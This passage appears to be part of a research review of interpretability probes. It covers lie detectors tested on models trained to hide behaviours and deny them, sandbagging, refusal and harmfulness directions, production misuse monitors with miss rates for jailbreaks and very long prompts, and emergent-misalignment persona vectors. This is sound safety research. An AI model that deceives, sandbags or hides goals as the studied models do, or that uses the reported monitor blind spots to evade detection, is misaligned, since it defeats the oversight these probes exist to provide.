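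So training data may need more than one kind of instruction failure, but adding a second kind of high-stakes conversation contributes almost nothing. Checkervarty suggests checking this in advance by training a probe on each kind and testing it on the others. On generated data, probes tested this way reached an AUROC of 0.98 for high-stakes situations and 0.80 for instruction-following. Running the same test between FIBS families would help explain why adding families had so little effect.

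### Combining kinds of lies without a gain

Lie detectors trained on some kinds of lie can perform poorly on others. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings, including sycophancy, sandbagging and false explanations of the model's own reasoning. They fine-tuned models to say whether they had lied, which changes the model's weights and is more powerful than using a probe. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. Combining datasets to make the training more diverse did not help.

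Detectors transferred between settings that looked alike. Training on examples of a model denying that it could do one task helped detect a model playing chess badly on purpose, but training on factual lies did not help detect deception in role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that the detectors learned the surface form of each setting. The labels may also have hurt transfer, since about a quarter of them changed when a stronger model reviewed them. The settings also cover quite different behaviours. For example, a model that gives a false account of its reasoning may not have access to the real cause of its answer, in which case it isn't knowingly saying anything false. FIBS uses a narrower definition of deception, which may be one reason its probes generalised better.

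Another attempt, using more varied instructions, left probe performance roughly unchanged. Natarajan and colleagues had found that the instructions affected a probe far more than the facts did, so their wider range of instructions looked like promising training data. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) retrained a standard deception probe on that data and tested it on 31 models that had been given many different reasons to lie. Median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, fell from 0.84 to 0.81. The effect varied widely between models, with accuracy rising from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B and falling from 0.95 to 0.82 on the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B.

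### Eight probes and one added format

The stress test by von Klinski and colleagues is more informative about which data help, because the eight earlier probes it covers differ mainly in training data. The table gives AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B. Under "own prompts", the true answers follow the ordinary assistant's prompt and the false ones follow the prompt for a character with false beliefs. Under "character's prompt", both kinds of answer follow the character's prompt. In the compliance test, only the false answer obeys a formatting instruction. One probe appears in two versions, and the last row shows a new probe by the same researchers.

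| Training data | Own prompts | Character's prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after honest or untruthful instructions, principal component | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions, classifier | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
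| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| 129,776 answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| One question about being helpful | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| One question about being deceptive | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| Chat statements plus forced-opposite questions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Role-play lowered some probes' scores much more than others. The probe trained on replies to "Did you lie?" fell the most, from 0.901 to 0.328. The probe trained on role-play fell less, and probes trained on two datasets in which the honest and dishonest examples share the same prompt barely fell. But all of these probes did badly on the compliance test. The only earlier probe that scored well on it was built from a question about being deceptive, and that probe ranked the answers in the wrong order on the characters' own prompts.

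The new probe is trained on the kind of data in the second row, plus one extra format. For example, the system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O, so "Yes" is true but disobedient. The new probe's data also covers an additional topic, but a version without that topic did just as well (0.981, 0.975 and 1.000). So the improvement came from the new format, which broke the link between truth and compliance, rather than from the extra topic.

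The training data also did not have to be balanced. In the two original formats, which make up two thirds of the training set, the true answer is also the compliant one. If the false answer is the compliant one in the remaining third, then two thirds of the true answers are compliant but only one third of the false ones. A difference of means would therefore keep a third of the compliance direction. The researchers used logistic regression, which can remove compliance completely once the data includes both kinds of example. This fits environment diversity and shift diversity, neither of which requires balance.

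*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a similar example from work by Kumar, in which a change of writing style alone reduced probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance. Training on examples in varied styles restored nearly perfect detection. Variety helped in this case because the examples varied in style, the feature that had misled the probes.

A perfect score on the compliance test is limited evidence that a probe detects deception, because the researchers designed the training data to remove that confound, and they expect to find others. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three of their confound tests, which cover compliance, the likelihood of the answer and the character's private beliefs. It scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt, so something other than those three confounds was skewing its score.

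### Text the model did not write

Most probe training data are off-policy, meaning that the model being probed did not write the text. A model's activations might differ between reading someone else's lie and producing its own. Only two of the probed models had written any of the text in FIBS, and they wrote 3% and 0.7% of the rows. The probes still worked on actions the agents chose themselves.

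Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether off-policy text could explain the probes' failures under role-play. Placing both answers under the character's prompt makes the true answers off-policy, because the character would not have given them. The researchers also placed both answers under the ordinary assistant's prompt, which makes the false answers off-policy instead. Seven of the nine earlier probe versions did better under the assistant's prompt, and the "Did you lie?" probe rose from 0.328 to 0.991. Off-policy text can't be the main cause if it does so little harm there. The direction of the confounds explains the failures better, because under the assistant's prompt the true answer is also the likely and compliant one.

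Hopkins and colleagues found that detectors trained mostly on a model's own lies can still fail. A broader mismatch between training and test data may matter more than whether the model wrote the lies itself. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used lie detectors to choose which answers needed careful checking during training. They also tried detectors built from other datasets, including one with just 612 simple statements. False alarms rose substantially when a detector's training data did not match the data it had to judge, and they concluded that the training data must cover the data being judged.

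### Models with hidden goals

Catching a model that has learned to hide something is a harder test for probes. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models that each had a secret behaviour, such as inventing citations or assuming that every user is a woman, and denied it when asked. When testing the detectors, they kept only lies in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the behaviour.

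The standard deception probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on models that had only been told to lie, and 0.52 on the trained models. Cooney and colleagues' "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Part of the drop comes from the threshold for calling something a lie, which they had set on ordinary text. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, which doesn't depend on the threshold and means they scored a random lie above a random honest answer about 75% of the time.

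The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When a model was prompted rather than trained to hide its belief about the user's gender, the standard probe's balanced accuracy was still at chance. Its AUROC was 0.68, well below its 0.91 on models that had simply been told to lie, so it detected this kind of lie only weakly even without the training. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted model, so it probably failed because of the training to hide the belief. More varied lies in the probes' training data could plausibly help the standard probe, but might help the "Did you lie?" probe less.

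Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues later tested their probes on seven of these models. With honest answers to control questions as the comparison, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, and the "Did you lie?" probe had 0.75. The larger and more varied training data may not explain the whole difference, because the axial probe was also more complex. Single-layer linear probes trained on the same FIBS data had medians from 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer, so the simpler probe gained 0.11 over the "Did you lie?" probe at the best layer and nothing at the worst. The 0.11 is an upper limit on the effect of the data, because the two studies also used different questions and a partly different set of models.

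Asking the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing the probabilities of a confession and a denial worked as well as the axial probe. Both methods had a median AUROC of 0.91 across these seven models and one more. Both did poorly on a model trained to give wrong answers to maths questions, where the probe reached 0.63. Including an example of the behaviour earlier in the conversation raised the probe's AUROC to 0.93. The researchers suggest that without a reminder, the model may not believe it has the hidden goal. If they are right, no amount of varied training data would have helped the probe in that case, because the model was not lying.

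### An experiment that would test the condition

A direct test would compare two training sets with the same number of rows and families, changing only which features occur together. The follow-up families in FIBS could supply the data. One set would contain only "yes" replies, so the reply would be a lie exactly when the first answer was dishonest. The other would contain all four combinations of honest or dishonest first answers with "yes" or "no" replies. The probes trained on each set would then be tested on "no" replies from families that neither had seen, where the reply is a lie when the first answer was honest.

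A probe that had learned to detect dishonest first answers would rank these replies in the wrong order, with an AUROC near 0. The theory doesn't rule this out in the restricted set, however many families the set contains. Running the experiment with few and many families would show whether topic variety helps anyway. If it did, the theorems wouldn't explain why the number of families matters.

A third training set could add "no" replies as 1% of the rows, or 390 exceptions in 39,000 rows. The theorems require only some exceptions, but a difference of means would still be almost completely confounded. The result would show how many exceptions a real classifier needs.

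An experiment on deception itself would have to use role-play and compliance in place of the honesty of the first answer. The restricted set would contain lies only in role-play and honest answers only outside it, and the test would use lies outside role-play and honest answers within it. Von Klinski and colleagues came close to this design for compliance, but the format they added also introduced yes-or-no questions, so the type of question changed along with the correlation.

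## Harmfulness, refusal and misaligned personas

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, because developers train them to. A direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones could therefore represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of both.

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Common | Rare: safety training has failed |
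| Harmless request | Rare: often the request only sounds dangerous, like asking how to kill a computer process | Common |

Only the rare cases can separate the concepts, and much of the research on refusal has left them out.

### One refusal direction or many

Arditi and colleagues computed a difference of means between harmful and harmless instructions for several chat models. They reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that this one direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal. For example, adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions.

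The finding shows that the direction controls refusal, but it doesn't show what the direction represents. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) call the same kind of vector both a "refusal direction" and a "harmfulness direction". *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) still computes its refusal direction by contrasting 450 harmful prompts with 450 harmless ones.

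Wollschläger and colleagues searched for more directions that control refusal, using optimisation instead of averages, and found cones of up to five dimensions. A cone is the set of all vectors

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

where the $b_i$ are perpendicular and at least one $\lambda_i$ is positive. Every vector in the cone controls refusal.

A cone doesn't have to mean several refusal concepts, because many perpendicular steering vectors can each strengthen a behaviour that depends on a single direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found better evidence for several mechanisms using a stricter test. They point out that intervening on one direction can change a perpendicular one in later layers, so they looked for directions where intervening on one leaves the others unchanged. They found more than one that controls refusal.

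Models also refuse for different reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 11 categories, from hate speech to requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between directions were mostly 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet steering along any of the directions had almost the same effect on 200 test prompts, 50 from each cell of the table above. The model refused more of the requests it should refuse, but also more harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as citing a policy or asking for missing details.

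These directions may differ partly because their topics differ. Most categories used the same pool of ordinary prompts for comparison, so the direction for crime, for example, also contains whatever distinguishes crime from ordinary topics.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the rare cases as a test in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting tokens. At each position, they found one cluster for refused harmful requests and another for answered harmless requests, then checked which cluster the rare cases were closer to.

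Harmful requests that the model answered had activations closer to those of other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but closer to those of other answered requests at the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that the model refused were closer to other harmless requests at the first position and to other refused requests at the second. So the activations seem to reflect harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal a few tokens later. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2. The similarity could be low partly because the directions were measured at different positions, since directions for the same concept can differ between tokens.

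Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates couldn't be used to distinguish the two. The researchers therefore added a question after each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

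A reader of the forum post about the paper objected that answering "No" is not refusing, since a model that refused would decline to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may only promote words that express refusal. That makes the label "refusal" less certain, but the different answers are still good evidence that the two directions have different effects.

The rare cases can introduce a confound. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) varied harm and alarming words independently in prompts to a small Qwen model and found that refusal depended mainly on harm. An earlier analysis had exaggerated the separation between harm and refusal because many of its refused harmless prompts contained alarming words.

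Harmfulness and refusal also seem to arise at different stages of training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) followed OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout training. By the end of pretraining, directions for moral content already had a cosine similarity of 0.999 to their final versions. The final refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 to the direction that the same contrast gave before post-training, compared with about 0.07 for a strict chance baseline.

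Those two figures aren't quite comparable, because only the second spans post-training. Over that stage, the similarity for moral content fell to 0.757, still far above 0.155. A model that hasn't learned to refuse can't have much of a refusal direction, so the earlier vector probably represented mostly harm or topic.

Reblitz-Richardson also swapped parts of the activations between 42 matched pairs of requests. In OLMo-3, refusal responded to a narrow signal of harm and not to the broader moral content that affected the model's moral judgements, whereas in Llama-3.1-8B it responded to broad moral content. The relation between the concepts therefore depends on how developers train a model, and they can change it on purpose. *HARC* (2026), a fine-tuning method, ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together to make safety training more robust.

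### Probes for harmful content in deployed systems

A harm probe can also detect topic instead of harm. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes for five models on 100 harmful requests and 100 everyday ones. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on broad test data, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it during an authorised investigation. At their original thresholds, the probes blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless requests in these pairs.

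Training on matched pairs raised AUROC to between 0.980 and 0.995 on the three models tested. The distinction was therefore present in the activations, but training on the broad data had not isolated it. However, a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 0.955 after similar training, so the members of each pair could still be told apart largely by their wording. Probes built from a reference set with 43 categories of request reached 0.945 to 0.974 without training on the pairs. The variety of requests may have helped, but Schwarz also used a different method and far more data.

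Google DeepMind faced the same confound in probes that detect misuse of Gemini for cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on attacks, ordinary traffic and "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Experts labelled the short ones. The table shows the share of attacks that two probes missed. One averages a linear score over all tokens, and the other is nonlinear and uses the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens.

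| Attacks | Kind included in training? | Missed by average | Missed by highest window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | Yes | 14% | 9% |
| Conversations that escalate | Yes | 63% | 26% |
| Very long prompts | No | 99% | 3% |
| Known ways around safeguards | No | 70% | 2% |
| Automated red-teaming | No | 48% | 42% |

The probe may have failed on long prompts even though it had learned the right direction, because averaging dilutes the harmful request. If the request takes up 900 of 900,000 tokens, averaging shrinks its contribution to a thousandth. Adding long prompts to another probe's training data cut its miss rate from 88% to 1%, at 22 times the training cost. The window did nearly as well without training on any long prompts. But changing the architecture helped little with automated red-teaming, and the researchers conclude that broad generalisation also requires diverse training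 data.

Anthropic screens exchanges with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe on all layers selects exchanges for a larger classifier to check. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained such a probe on synthetic exchanges generated from written rules, and found that using more than about a quarter of the dataset did not improve it. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The researchers suggest that training data closer to real traffic could improve the classifiers further.

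In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at Reflection AI trained a probe with a memory of earlier tokens. Its accuracy rose as training data increased, and was still rising at about a million labelled passages. The final version detected 93.1% of harmful passages while flagging 5.4% of harmless conversations in a difficult test set. On ordinary coding sessions, it flagged only 0.56%.

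The results may differ because a linear probe has less to learn than one that tracks a conversation. The data sources also differ. Reflection AI combined simulated attacks with real traffic and examples from vendors. Training on simulated computer systems mostly transferred to real ones within the same attack campaign, but covering cases outside the campaign required the real traffic and vendor examples. Alfano and colleagues expect that probes for other harms, such as help with biological weapons, will need their own data.

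Their labels also capture cases that whole-conversation labels hide, such as a harmful request for malware followed by a harmless refusal. In matched comparisons, labelling each passage separately made probes better at locating harm, while labelling whole conversations made them better at detecting whether a conversation contained any harm.

### Persona vectors and a shared direction for misalignment

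Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as directions for character traits such as evil. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts from a plain-language description of the trait, automatically produces two contrasting sets of activations, and takes the difference of their means. The persona coordinates for detecting deception also come from averages over characters, but each persona vector targets one named trait.

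These vectors can help monitor training. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that how far a model shifted along a persona vector during fine-tuning correlated strongly with how much it then showed the trait. They proposed measuring training data along the vectors to flag suspicious datasets before training. They also found that training on maths problems with invalid solutions made a model more evil, though nothing in the data was about evil.

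When training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated areas, researchers call it emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on nine such datasets, one of insecure code and eight of bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. All nine made the model broadly misaligned, while good advice on the same subjects did not.

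To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on activations from part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. One latent, which they named "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models. Steering towards it made the original model misaligned, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned ones.

Other researchers have found similar overlap without autoencoders. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) cites Soligo, Chen and others, who found that misalignment directions converge across fine-tuning subjects. In a small Qwen model, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found three attention heads that contributed to misalignment after each of three narrow fine-tunes. Activations from these heads were partly interchangeable across the three models.

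The overlap is only partial. Vetter and colleagues studied four open models and found 25 features that could each cause misalignment. On one prompt, the three strongest in Gemma 2 9B led to megalomania, rigid rules about gender and calls for mass mobilisation. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) fine-tuned a larger Qwen model on six datasets and found different kinds of persona depending on the subject. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also does more general damage, weakening the model's ability to keep characters distinct. If so, part of the shared change isn't a malicious persona.

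### Whether narrow data is enough

A narrow dataset can move a model along a direction without creating that direction or showing a researcher what it represents. Varied data may therefore still be needed, even if bad car advice can bring out the same direction as bad medical advice.

Several results suggest that the direction had already formed during pretraining. Wang and colleagues also caused broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, which gives a model only a score for each answer and so provides little information about any persona. They infer that training may draw on a representation the model already has. Fine-tuning had similar effects on a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so the direction probably doesn't come from learning to refuse.

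Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the source of the misalignment features. The features responded most to texts about villains, domination and coercive control, and some to sarcasm or to getting around restrictions. The evidence is correlational, and the documents came from an open collection that may not match the models' training data. A direct test would be to add or remove such texts during pretraining and check whether the features change.

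Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on them did. Up to 10.4% of replies were then misaligned, compared with 4.0% for the same model when the synthetic data came from random documents. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role instead of teaching a new one, which would explain why so little data is enough.

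The research still relied on variety, most of which was in the pretraining data and in the autoencoder trained on it. With that autoencoder, Wang and colleagues could find the most relevant latents from a single misaligned model. When no autoencoder is available, averaging the shifts from several subjects should help, just as using more families of lies averages out the bias specific to each family.

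Averaging across the nine datasets also preserves anything else they share besides misalignment. GPT-4o wrote all nine, and in each an assistant gives bad answers to ordinary questions. Adding a tenth dataset on a new subject, produced the same way, would not separate malice from incompetence.

Varied pretraining does not guarantee that a direction represents a single concept. Villains in fiction often lie, threaten and mock in the same scene, so a "toxic persona" feature may combine all three. A direction can also form mostly after pretraining, as the refusal direction did in OLMo-3.

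### Which combinations occur and which need constructing

The theorems on environment and shift diversity depend on which concepts vary independently. In ordinary data, some combinations of concepts involving harm and personas are common and others almost never appear.

| Concepts to separate | Common in ordinary data | Usually needs finding or constructing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness and refusal | Refused harmful requests, answered harmless ones | Refused harmless requests, answered harmful ones |
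| Harmfulness and topic | Attacks, everyday questions | Legitimate work on dangerous topics |
| Harmful request and harmful reply | Ordinary exchanges where both are harmless | Harmful requests with safe replies, labelled separately |
| Malice and bad advice | Villains who do harm, helpful experts | Honest mistakes, malicious characters who give accurate advice |

For harmfulness and refusal, one of the two rare combinations, refused harmless requests or answered harmful ones, is enough in principle. Suppose activations are a linear function of the concepts, and a researcher has refused harmful requests, answered harmless ones and refused harmless ones. The two harmless groups differ only in refusal, and the two refused groups differ only in harmfulness, so shift diversity holds for these two concepts. Answered harmful requests can serve as a check on linearity, because the change in activations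 from harmless to harmful should be the same whether or not the model refuses.

Real examples bring in other concepts, as the refused prompts with alarming words did. Models can also refuse harmless requests because they are incomplete or impossible, like those Joad and colleagues used. These differ from ordinary requests in other ways, so it is safer to use both these and the prompts with alarming words.

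Better safety training makes models less likely to accept harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. If a model refused every harmful request and nothing else, its normal behaviour would provide no data for separating harmfulness from refusal. Harmless but incomplete requests would still help, since a good model should decline to guess. Researchers could also use harmful text in tasks where refusing is inappropriate, such as sorting messages for a moderator.

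Malice is harder to separate from bad advice. Wang and colleagues' datasets compare good and bad advice on the same subject, which controls for the subject but not for the adviser's intention. A better dataset would include sincere advisers who are wrong and malicious ones who are right. Labelling it would raise the same difficulty as telling lies from honest errors.
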